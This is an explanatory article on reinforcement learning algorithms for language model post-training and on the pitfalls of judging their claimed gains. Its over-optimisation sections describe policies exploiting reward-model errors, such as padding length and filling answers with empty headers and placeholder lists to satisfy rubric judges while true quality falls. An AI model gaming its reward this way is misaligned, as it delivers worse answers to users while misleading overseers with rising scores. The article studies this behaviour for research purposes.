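# Testing claimed improvements in reinforcement learning for language models: over-optimised rewards, noisy feedback and failed replications

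## What does a claim for a new post-training algorithm consist of?

Developers first train a large language model on a very large body of writing to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. At that point it can continue a passage but makes a poor assistant. Post-training is all the training that comes afterwards. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes it as a series of stages that draw on three methods. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it learns to score well on a reward that stands in for people's preferences. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it practises tasks whose results a program can check, such as a maths problem with a known answer or code with unit tests.

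New algorithms for the reinforcement learning stages appear frequently, and most come with a table in which the new algorithm scores higher than earlier ones. The claim is that a change in a formula produced the difference between two test scores. The formulas are few and closely related, so a reader can see fairly exactly what a new one changes, but the difference in scores is harder to interpret.

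### The training loop

Researchers call the model being trained the policy. Given a prompt $x$, it assigns a probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ to every possible response $y$, where $\theta$ is the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In each round, the policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, and a scorer gives each response a number, the reward. An optimiser then changes $\theta$ slightly to make responses with high rewards more probable and the others less probable. The next round starts with new responses from the updated policy.

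Most of the algorithms pursue some version of a single objective, expected reward minus a penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write it as:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts and over the responses that the policy generates. The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from it. KL divergence measures the distance moved:

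$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The penalty is zero when the trained policy and the reference policy give every response the same probability, and it grows as the trained policy shifts probability onto responses that the reference policy rarely gave. It keeps the trained policy close to the kind of text on which the reward is accurate. Further from that text, the score can keep rising after quality has stopped improving, which is called over-optimisation. The penalty also keeps the responses varied.

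In RLHF the reward comes from a reward model. People compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and developers fit the reward model to these choices. In the usual Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is $\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$, where $r(x,y)$ is the score for response $y$ to prompt $x$ and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. If two responses score equally, each has a 50% chance of being preferred, and a response that scores one point higher than the other should be preferred about 73% of the time.

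In RLVR, a verifier replaces the reward model, and its rule can be very short. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gave a response a reward of 1 if its final answer matched the known one and −1 otherwise. The researchers also had a language model rewrite the questions so that every answer was a whole number, which a program can easily compare. For example, one problem had the answer $11-2\sqrt{6}$. The rewritten version gives the answer's form as $k-m\sqrt{n}$ and asks for $k+m+n$, which is 19.

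Many RLVR recipes drop the KL penalty. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, reason that a fixed rule, unlike a learned reward model, stays accurate as the policy drifts. Dropping the penalty also saves the memory and computation that the reference policy needs. Yu and colleagues left it out because a model that learns long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point.

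### PPO, GRPO and DPO

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the oldest of the three algorithms from which most new ones descend. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, developed it at OpenAI for simulated robots and video games. Its purpose is to let the optimiser take several steps on one batch of samples without wrecking the policy. In notation suited to language models, it maximises

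$$J_{\text{PPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_t\big[\min(\rho_t A_t,\ \bar\rho_t A_t)\big],\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

The index $t$ runs over the tokens of a response, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. The策 policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$ generated the batch, and the ratio $\rho_t$ measures how much more or less probable the token has become since then. The advantage $A_t$ measures how much better the outcome was than expected, and it is positive for a token that training should make more probable. The clipped ratio $\bar\rho_t$ equals $\rho_t$ when $\rho_t$ is between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, and otherwise equals the nearer limit; $\varepsilon$ is typically 0.2.

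If a token with a positive advantage had probability 0.10 when the policy generated it, the objective rises until that probability reaches 0.12 and is then flat, so raising it further on this batch does not increase the objective. Taking the minimum matters when an earlier step has moved a token's probability in the wrong direction. The unclipped term is then the smaller one, so its gradient still applies and the optimiser can reverse the change.

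To know what to expect, PPO trains a second network, the value model, which predicts the reward from each point in the response. For a language model this network is usually about as large as the policy itself. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, removed it. Their algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), generates a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt and compares them with each other:

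$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

$$J_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{S_1+\dots+S_G}{G}\right],\qquad S_i=\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\Big\{\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \bar\rho_{i,t}A_i\big)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\Big\}$$

In these formulas, $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$, std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, $S_i$ is the response's contribution to the objective, averaged over its tokens, $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in the response, $\rho_{i,t}$ is the PPO ratio for token $t$ of response $i$, and $\bar\rho_{i,t}$ is its clipped version. KL is a per-token estimate of the divergence from the reference policy. Every token in a response has the same advantage. The KL penalty is part of the objective, whereas RLHF with PPO usually subtracts it from the reward.

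Direct preference optimization (DPO) does away with both the reward model and the generation of new responses during training. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that the penalised objective has an exact solution, $\pi^*(y\mid x)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}/Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response. But the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that developers can minimise directly on a file of recorded preferences:

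$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(h_w-h_l)\big],\qquad h_k=\beta\big(\log\pi_\theta(y_k\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_k\mid x)\big)$$

The preferred response is $y_w$ and the rejected one is $y_l$. The term $h_k$, where $k$ is $w$ or $l$, is the reward formula above with the cancelled term removed and the exact solution replaced by the policy in training. The average is over the recorded pairs. Each training step makes $y_w$ more probable and $y_l$ less probable, giving most weight to the pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order.

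### One GRPO update by hand

Suppose a policy answers one maths question four times and the verifier returns the rewards 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5, and every reward is 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1. The optimiser therefore pushes up the probability of every token in the first and last answers and pushes down the probability of every token in the middle two. On the first step, the current and old policies are identical, so all the ratios equal 1 and clipping has no effect.

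Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that this update points from the average wrong answer towards the average right one, and that the standard deviation of the group's rewards scales its size. This holds for right-or-wrong rewards, leaving aside response length, clipping and the KL term. Here the standard deviation is 0.5, the largest possible. If only one of the four answers had been right, it would have been 0.43, with an advantage of +1.73 for the right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. If all four had been right, or all four wrong, every advantage would have been zero and the question would have contributed nothing to the update.

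### Variants that change one term

A practitioner's text, *What Broke & Why* (2026), describes each of the well-known variants as "GRPO with one or two terms changed". Dr. GRPO, proposed by Liu and colleagues, removes two divisions. Removing the division by the standard deviation shrinks the advantages in the worked example to +0.5, −0.5, −0.5, +0.5. The amount of shrinkage varies from question to question, so a larger learning rate can't cancel it as it could a uniform shrinkage. A question with one right answer in four has 87% of the weight of an evenly split one under GRPO, but 75% under Dr. GRPO.

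Liu and colleagues call GRPO's extra weight on very easy and very hard questions a difficulty bias. *What Broke & Why* makes the stronger claim that advantages are larger at these extremes than when answers split evenly between right and wrong. This is true of the one answer that differs from the rest, which has an advantage of 1.73 against 1 in an even split, but the update as a whole is still largest for the even split. Lambert gives a reason to hesitate before removing the bias, since the model may have the most to learn from a hard question that it got right once by luck.

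The other deleted division is by response length. If one wrong answer runs to 100 tokens and another to 400, GRPO gives each token of the longer answer a quarter of the downward push. Over many updates, this weaker penalty makes the policy drift towards long wrong answers. Liu and colleagues divide by a constant instead, and the main benefit they report is shorter wrong answers at similar accuracy, which is a different kind of claim from a higher score.

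Algorithms with different names can also make nearly the same update. An earlier algorithm, RLOO (for "leave one out"), compares each reward with the mean of the *other* rewards in the group. For the four answers above, this gives +2/3, −2/3, −2/3, +2/3. These are the Dr. GRPO advantages multiplied by 4/3, a constant that can be included in the learning rate.

DAPO makes four changes. Yu and colleagues raised the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28 because the symmetric limit restricts improbable tokens most. Under that limit, a token at probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 on one batch, while a token at 0.9 is not restricted in practice. They average the loss over all tokens in the group, so that long responses count in proportion to their length. They also discard groups in which the answers are all right or all wrong and generate more until the batch is full. Bay and Yearick put the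 share of such groups at 44% for groups of eight, on a set of 215,608 maths problems with known success rates. Finally, DAPO adds a penalty for responses that approach the length limit.

Two further variants change the ratio $\rho$ or how it is used. Lambert explains that token-by-token ratios become erratic for long responses and for very large models that use only part of their network for each token. Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO) replaces them with one clipped ratio per response, the geometric mean of the token ratios. Clipped importance sampling policy optimization (CISPO) keeps the token ratios but uses them only as capped weights on each token's contribution, so a token that has passed the clipping limit still contributes to the update. Under PPO or GRPO that token would stop contributing, even though it may be a rare one that begins an important step of reasoning.

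DPO has enough variants to fill a survey, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025). Most of them change part of the loss. IPO, for instance, replaces the logistic function with a squared error, and SimPO drops the reference policy and divides by response length. The number of GRPO variants is growing at least as fast. *Skip-Connected Rollouts for Mid-Trajectory Rewards in GRPO* (2026) adds another, and its reference list includes about a dozen methods, among them ESPO, GTPO, CAPO, AAPO, DEPO and GEPO.

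### The evidence at release

Developers of a new algorithm usually report results on one or two base models and a few benchmarks. They run the baselines themselves or copy baseline scores from other papers. The main experiments for six algorithms illustrate the scale.

| Algorithm | Models trained | Tests | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (2017) | Small networks for robot control and Atari games | 7 simulated robot tasks, 49 games | The developers' own runs of older algorithms |
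| DPO (2023) | Language models of up to 6 billion parameters | Sentiment, summaries, dialogue | PPO and other preference methods |
| GRPO (2024) | One model of 7 billion parameters | School and competition maths | The same model before reinforcement learning; other groups' models |
| Dr. GRPO (2025) | Qwen2.5-1.5B, with a check on Llama-3.2-3B | Five maths benchmarks | The developers' own GRPO run |
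| DAPO (2025) | Qwen2.5-32B | One maths contest, AIME 2024 | The developers' own GRPO run; DeepSeek's reported score |
| GRPO-RoAR (2026) | A model of 1.5 billion parameters | Five maths benchmarks | The developers' own runs; some copied scores |

Comparisons with other groups' models are weak evidence about the algorithm. Shao and colleagues' model improved from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, after GRPO training. This is good evidence that the training helped that model. The same results table lists a PPO-trained model, Math-Shepherd-Mistral 7B, at 33.0%. That model started from a different base model, so the gap of nearly 19 points doesn't show which algorithm is better.

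The DAPO results show how much a gain can depend on the baseline. Yu and colleagues' GRPO run scored 30 on AIME 2024 and the full DAPO system scored 50, a gain of 20 points. DeepSeek had reported 47 using reinforcement learning on the same base model, which would make the gain only 3 points. Yu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek left important training details out of its report. If so, DeepSeek may already have used techniques much like DAPO's, and 17 of the 20 points may come from comparing DAPO with a plain GRPO run that others already knew how to improve.

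A newer example, *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization* (October 2026), introduces GRPO-RoAR and reports an average score 6.0 points above GRPO's on five benchmarks, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.6. Many releases report no interval. This one comes from resampling the test problems, so it accounts for chance in which questions the benchmarks contain but not in the training run. The gain is smaller, 2.1 points, on pass@4, the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds. In the same experiments, GRPO-CARE, an earlier variant, beat plain GRPO by half a point on single attempts but scored 1.1 points below it on pass@4.

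Nathan Lambert wrote in August 2026 that knowing how the algorithms work helps a reader judge whether a new one is fake or has potential, and he added in brackets that "no new algorithm will be proven right out of the gates". The remark appears in *5 useful things you'll learn in my new post-training textbook (shipping now!)*, a post advertising his book on the newsletter Interconnects. On this view, the evidence available at release can show at most that an algorithm has potential. Lambert does not claim that most new algorithms are fake, or that later work can never establish one. The remark is an experienced practitioner's aside, and he offers no data to support it.

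Early evidence can also understate an algorithm's benefits. Lambert notes in the book that GSPO and CISPO came from organisations training very large models, and that their benefits may be weaker in small academic experiments. If so, a failed replication on a small model would be weak evidence about how well they work at the scale their developers designed them for.

### The parts of a reported gain

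A reported gain is the new method's score minus the baseline's, and the two runs nearly always differ in more than the algorithm. It helps to write the gain as a sum:

*reported gain = effect of the algorithm + differences in tuning + compute + software + evaluation settings + leakage + chance*

The sum is only a way to keep track of the parts, which interact and so do not simply add up. For example, a change to the clipping rule may help at one learning rate and hurt at another. The sum also covers only the test score, and whether that score tracks the quality people care about is a separate problem.

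Tuning covers the settings that developers choose by trial, such as the learning rate or the clip range, and it can change which method scores higher. In the original PPO experiments, Schulman and colleagues compared clipping with a KL penalty on seven robot tasks, with several settings of each, and scaled the scores so that a random policy gets 0. Clipping scored highest, at 0.82, with $\varepsilon=0.2$. With $\varepsilon=0.3$ it scored 0.70, below the best KL penalty at 0.74, so an experiment that tried clipping only at that value would have favoured the KL penalty.

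Compute is the amount of generation and training each method gets. DAPO reached its score in half as many training steps as DeepSeek's run, but a DAPO step generates extra responses to replace the groups it discards. Yu and colleagues report that this barely lengthened training, because the slowest responses dominate the generation time. On a system with a different bottleneck, the extra responses could add more training time.

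Software matters because a library may not implement the formula in the paper. Liu and colleagues found that all five public implementations of PPO they examined divide the loss by response length, a step that is not in the PPO objective. A "PPO baseline" from any of them therefore contains the length bias that Dr. GRPO removes.

Evaluation settings include the wording around each question, the length limit, the number of attempts and the scoring rule. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% on five maths benchmarks when given only the bare question. The same untrained model scored 0.0% with the prompt template from DeepSeek's R1 work. Training that only accustomed the model to the template could therefore look like a large gain in reasoning. The scoring rule can also change which algorithm wins. PPO won 30 of 49 Atari games on average reward over all of training, but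 only 19 on the final 100 episodes, where the rival algorithm ACER won 28.

Leakage, or contamination, means that test questions or their answers were in the model's training data. Its effect does not cancel out when both methods start from the same model, because one method may draw out memorised answers better than the other.

Chance affects a reported score in at least two ways. The training seed fixes the random choices made during training, such as the order of the data, and the evaluation seed fixes those made while the finished model answers the test. Repeating the test reduces only the variation from the evaluation seed. Yu and colleagues averaged 32 passes over AIME, which steadies the score of one trained model but cannot show how a second training run would have scored. They warn that small changes in the starting conditions can grow during reinforcement learning into large differences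 in the outcome.

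## Why can the reward keep rising after the model has stopped improving?

Training optimises a proxy reward, which stands in for a better measure of quality called the gold reward, such as the judgement of the people who will use the model. Early in a run the two usually rise together. Later, in what is called over-optimisation, the proxy reward can keep rising while the gold reward levels off or falls. A proxy reward that rises until the end of training therefore doesn't show that the model was still improving.

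In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity tends to collapse "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Lambert quotes this in *Over Optimization*, a chapter of his book, alongside the popular version now known as Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A reward model predicts people's choices fairly well on ordinary responses, but training searches for the responses that score highest, which are no longer ordinary.

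Over-optimisation is different from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training questions and worse on new ones, so developers can detect the problem by holding some questions back. That doesn't help when the reward model is at fault, because it will overrate responses to new questions too. To detect over-optimisation, developers need a second scorer that played no part in training. Lambert describes an early example from 2022, in which Bai and colleagues split a preference dataset in half, fitted a reward model to each half and trained the policy against one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model stopped carrying over to the other. Two models fitted to halves of one dataset probably share many mistakes, so this test is likely to understate the problem.

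### A reward model in place of people

Measuring the gold reward with people is expensive because every point on the curve takes many judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead simulated the judgements with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, whose scores they treated as the truth. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. The researchers then fitted smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to 90,000 of these labels and kept the rest for validation. Finally, they optimised a GPT-3 policy against each proxy and scored its responses with both the proxy and the gold model.

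The experiments used two methods to optimise the proxy reward. One was best-of-$n$ sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged, generates $n$ responses to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. The other was reinforcement learning with PPO, in most runs without a KL penalty. For both methods, the KL divergence measured how far the responses had moved from the starting policy. For best-of-$n$ it is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, which is about 6 when choosing among 1,000 responses and about 10 when choosing among 60,000.

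With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, two simple formulas described the gold reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the method and the reward model. Roughly, $a$ sets how fast quality rises at first, and $b$ sets how fast over-optimisation reduces that gain. The starting policy has a gold reward of zero, and one unit of gold reward is one standard deviation of the gold model's scores.

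Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying several and keeping the ones that fitted, not by deriving them from theory. The formula for reinforcement learning cannot be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite. The best-of-$n$ formula has stronger support, because they chose it using data up to $n=1{,}000$ and it then predicted the results of a later experiment with $n=60{,}000$ well.

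### Finding the peak

For reinforcement learning, the gold reward peaks where the slope of the curve is zero:

$$\frac{dR_{\text{RL}}}{dd}=a-b\log d-b=0\quad\Longrightarrow\quad d^*=e^{\,a/b-1},\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d^*)=b\,d^*$$

Take $a=1$ and $b=0.4$ as an example. The peak is then at $d=e^{1.5}$, or about 4.5.

| Distance $d$ | KL divergence | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 1.68 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.79 |
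| 5.3 | 28 | 1.76 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.35 |
| 12.2 | 148 | 0 |

The curve is fairly flat around the top, so stopping a little early or late loses little of the gain. But at $d=8$ the policy has lost a quarter of its best gain, and at about $d=12.2$ it is no better than before training.

Now suppose that two algorithms, A and B, both follow this curve, but A moves along it one and a half times as fast. Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ grows roughly in proportion to the steps. If both runs stop when A has reached 4.5, B has reached 3, and A has the higher gold reward, 1.79 to 1.68. If both runs last about 1.8 times as long, A reaches 8 and B reaches 5.3, and B has the higher gold reward, 1.76 to 1.35. A would therefore look better in a paper that used the shorter runs, and B in one that used the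 longer runs. The algorithms would tie if each were judged at its best checkpoint, the saved version with the highest gold reward. A's one real advantage is that it reaches the peak in two-thirds of the steps.

The proxy reward would not show any of this. In the experiments it eventually grew roughly in line with $d$, so A would finish the longer run with a much higher proxy reward than B but worse responses. A higher reward curve shows that an algorithm optimised the reward harder, which helps with debugging. It is evidence of better responses only to the extent that the proxy is still reliable at that distance.

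In the reinforcement learning runs, larger proxy reward models had a smaller $b$ and almost the same $a$. In the example, reducing $b$ from 0.4 to 0.35 moves the peak from 4.5 to 6.4 and raises its height from 1.79 to 2.24. This increase in height is four times the difference between A and B in the shorter runs, so if a new algorithm is tested with a better reward model than its baseline, its whole gain could come from the reward model. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. One pass over four times as many comparisons gave a higher gold reward than one pass over the original set, but four passes over the original set did not.

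In theory, refreshing the reward model during training has a similar effect. Gao and colleagues used their formula to calculate the effect of collecting new comparisons and refitting the reward model at regular distances. With $k$ rounds, the gold reward gains an extra $b\,d\log k$. In the example at $d=8$, two rounds give a gold reward of 3.56 instead of 1.35. The calculation assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, and the researchers did not run the experiment. Still, it suggests why a comparison of update formulas should not give one method fresh feedback and the other a fixed reward model.

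### KL penalties as early stopping

A KL penalty is the standard protection against over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues varied its strength while holding the policy and the reward model at 1.2 billion parameters each. A stronger penalty made the policy settle closer to its starting point, but the gold reward at any given distance was the same as without the penalty. The penalty therefore worked like early stopping. It also raised the proxy reward at a given distance, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold rewards.

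Lambert's chapter says that a stronger penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given KL distance, but the experiment found no such benefit. This doesn't rule out a benefit elsewhere, because the experiment used one set of prompts and mostly default PPO settings, and Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to those settings. But it is a reason to check any algorithm that adds a new constraint and beats an unconstrained baseline. If the baseline was trained past its peak, an earlier checkpoint might do just as well.

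Gao and colleagues advise against comparing reinforcement learning with best-of-$n$ sampling by stopping both at the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning needed a far larger KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement, and also a larger one to over-optimise. This is because best-of-$n$ searches close to the starting policy, while each step of reinforcement learning builds on the last. A policy can also drift in ways that increase the KL divergence without affecting either reward, such as by using certain phrases more often. Conversely, a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal while adding little to the KL divergence.

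When the researchers plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak. A comparison at equal KL would have hidden this. KL is still useful for comparing runs of a single method. For instance, policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence when trained against the same reward model, although the larger one started out better and improved less.

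### Random error and systematic error

Some of the gap between proxy and gold is plain bad luck in measurement. Suppose the proxy score of a response is its gold score plus random noise, with both normally distributed around zero. If $X$ is the gold score, $Z$ the noise and $\hat x$ the proxy score, the expected gold score is

$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid \hat x]=\hat x\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

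When the noise in the proxy score varies as much as the true quality does, a response that scores 2 on the proxy has a gold score of 1 on average. Half of the apparent gain comes from selecting responses whose noise happened to be high, but the other half is real however far the selection goes. In this model, a higher proxy score always means a higher expected gold score, so noise of this kind cannot make the expected gold score peak and then decline.

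Gao and colleagues attribute the decline to systematic error in the reward model, which may learn a rule that holds for the responses in its training data but fails beyond them. If longer answers were usually better in the data, for example, the model may reward length without limit, and the policy will keep adding words after they have stopped helping. Noise averages out over many responses, but a systematic error raises the reward every time the policy exploits it. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the $b$ term to systematic error and part of the shortfall in $a$ to noise. This is their interpretation of the curves, since the experiment did not separate the two.

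A new algorithm that is better at finding high-reward responses is also better at finding responses that score highly because of the reward model's systematic errors, and more optimisation makes those responses more common in its output. Verifiers in RLVR can also have both kinds of error.

The simulation also leaves out the gap between the gold model and what people want, since the gold model only imitated human judgement and people's choices do not always match their wishes. The gold model and the proxies shared the GPT-3 architecture, so they may have agreed more than a reward model and a person would. The shape of the curve is therefore a better guide to real training than the position of its peak.

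### The same curve without a reward model

DPO over-optimises even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related losses, IPO and SLiC, each with seven strengths of the KL constraint. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. For all three losses, the model's win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased.

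Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well as the formula, so the experiment is better evidence that win rates rise and then fall than that they follow this exact formula.

The timing matters more for anyone comparing algorithms. Runs with a loose KL constraint did best after only 25% of the data and then got worse. Comparing methods after one full pass, a natural place to stop, would therefore have measured how far each had declined. IPO declined less than DPO, so it might look like the better learner only because it had changed the model less. For DPO and SLiC, the training statistics gave no usable warning, because neither the loss nor the accuracy with which the policy ranked preference pairs was closely related to the quality of its summaries.

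### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues saw that more preference data delayed the decline, but they found no clean formula for it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If a developer has $M$ comparisons and allows the policy a KL divergence of up to $K$, the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

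$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\,K)}$$

In this argument, training is modelled as choosing one response from a large pool whose gold scores are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best of $N$ draws lies about $\sqrt{2\log N}$ standard deviations above the average. A KL budget of $K$ lets a policy do about as well as picking the best of $e^K$ candidates, so its gain is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The amount of comparison data also limits the gain. $M$ comparisons can involve at most $2M$ different responses and give no information about the rest, so the policy cannot beat the best of those $2M$. This limits its gain to about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(2M)}$, and the lower of the two limits applies.

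The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. Raising the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 justifies only about 6 more units of KL and raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by about 40%. A smaller budget misses some of the improvement that the data could support. With a larger one, the policy starts to choose among responses that the reward model cannot rank reliably.

Real responses are not independent draws, because a reward model can generalise from one response to similar ones, so the formula needs experimental support. Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard and fitted proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters to between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. They then measured the highest gold reward they could get by using each proxy to choose among up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts.

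With exact labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 97% to 99% of the variation in this peak. With noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the exact ones, it explained about 95% to 96%. The data clearly rule out growth as fast as $\sqrt M$ or $M$, which explained 80% and 57% of the variation for the smallest proxy with exact labels. They barely distinguish $\sqrt{\log M}$ from $\log M$. For the same proxy and labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% and $\log M$ 99.0%, and $\log M$ fit slightly better with noisy labels. Both formulas imply steeply diminishing returns to data.

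Choosing the best stopping point for each proxy tests how the gain depends on $M$, but it is a weaker test of the advice to match $K$ to $M$. Aouad and colleagues also only selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model, and they leave policy training to future work. PPO uses KL much less efficiently than selection does, so a developer shouldn't copy a budget of $\log M$ straight into a PPO or GRPO run. In those runs too, the right stopping point depends on the feedback data, so two algorithms tuned on a small preference dataset may rank differently on a large one.

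### Rubrics and the choice of checkpoint

Many tasks have no answer that a program can check, so developers now often use rubrics for them. A rubric lists criteria for a prompt, and a judge model decides which of them a response meets. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows that such rewards produce the same curve.

In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on medical rubrics. Every 20 steps they tested it on HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 medical prompts with rubrics written by physicians. The judge used in training graded each response, and so did a stronger model from another company, whose score served as the gold reward. The gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and fell to about 28% by step 600, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. In a parallel experiment on science questions, the gold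 score fell by more than 21 points from its peak. The training judge's score rose even though the test prompts were new to the policy, so testing on new questions does not reveal over-optimisation if the same judge grades the answers.

The stronger judge is also a model and may be wrong about quality. Yang and colleagues reason that a fixed bias would shift all of the judge's scores up or down, so it could not make them fall while the training reward rose. A bias that grew as the policy changed could do this, and they can't rule one out. However, the responses support their view that quality fell. Late in training, they consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, which satisfy a criterion such as "well-organized" regardless of content. On science questions, every late response ran to the length limit.

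Their remedy, Rubric Dropout, removes a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that no single criterion earns reward every time. All responses to a prompt face the same reduced rubric, because GRPO compares them with each other. The gold scores for the 8-billion-parameter model, in percent, look quite different depending on the checkpoint:

| Criteria removed | Medical, best checkpoint | Medical, steps 400–600 | Science, best checkpoint | Science, steps 400–600 |
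|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Late in training, removing half the criteria raises scores by about 2 points on medicine and 7 on science, compared with 0.3 and 2.3 at the best checkpoints. Most of the benefit therefore comes from a gentler decline after the peak, and a developer who stopped the ordinary run near its peak would already have most of the quality. Even with dropout, the best science run fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600. Dropout is most useful to developers who can't afford to find the peak with the stronger judge, which costs 20 times as much as the training judge. Yang and colleagues used the stronger judge only for periodic tests because of this cost.

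They also ran POW3R, a rival method that gives more weight to the criteria on which responses differ most. It averaged 27.0% on medicine in the late window, below the ordinary run's 28.2%, but its best checkpoint scored 31.0% against the ordinary run's 31.2%. POW3R therefore looks harmful if judged by its late scores, but not if judged by its best checkpoint, where the two runs are nearly equal.

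Merely slowing training would also delay the decline, so Yang and colleagues compared runs at equal levels of exploitation. They measured exploitation by how often the training judge credited a criterion that the stronger judge rejected. After the first full pass through the data, the dropout run had the higher gold score at every matched point on medicine, by 0.2 to 2.5 points, and at nearly every point on science. If this result holds up, dropout changes the curve itself, unlike the KL penalty in Gao and colleagues' experiment. But each condition had only one training run, so differences of a point or two could be due to chance.

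### When there is no peak

Whether an imperfect reward leads to over-optimisation depends on whether its errors favour the responses that training moves towards. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives a simple example of harmless errors, in which the proxy reward equals the true reward plus a constant. The constant makes every score wrong but doesn't change the ranking of responses, so optimising the proxy can't make them worse. Lambert calls over-optimisation "fundamental and unavoidable" in RLHF because the reward is a learned model and not a full description of the goal, but this is too strong as a general claim about imperfect rewards.

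Wahi also cites 2025 work by Khalaf and colleagues on selection among samples, which found that quality can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on the conditions. Distance from the starting policy doesn't determine which of these happens. A policy may move far in a direction where the proxy is accurate, or a short step may take it to an exploit that was already fairly common.

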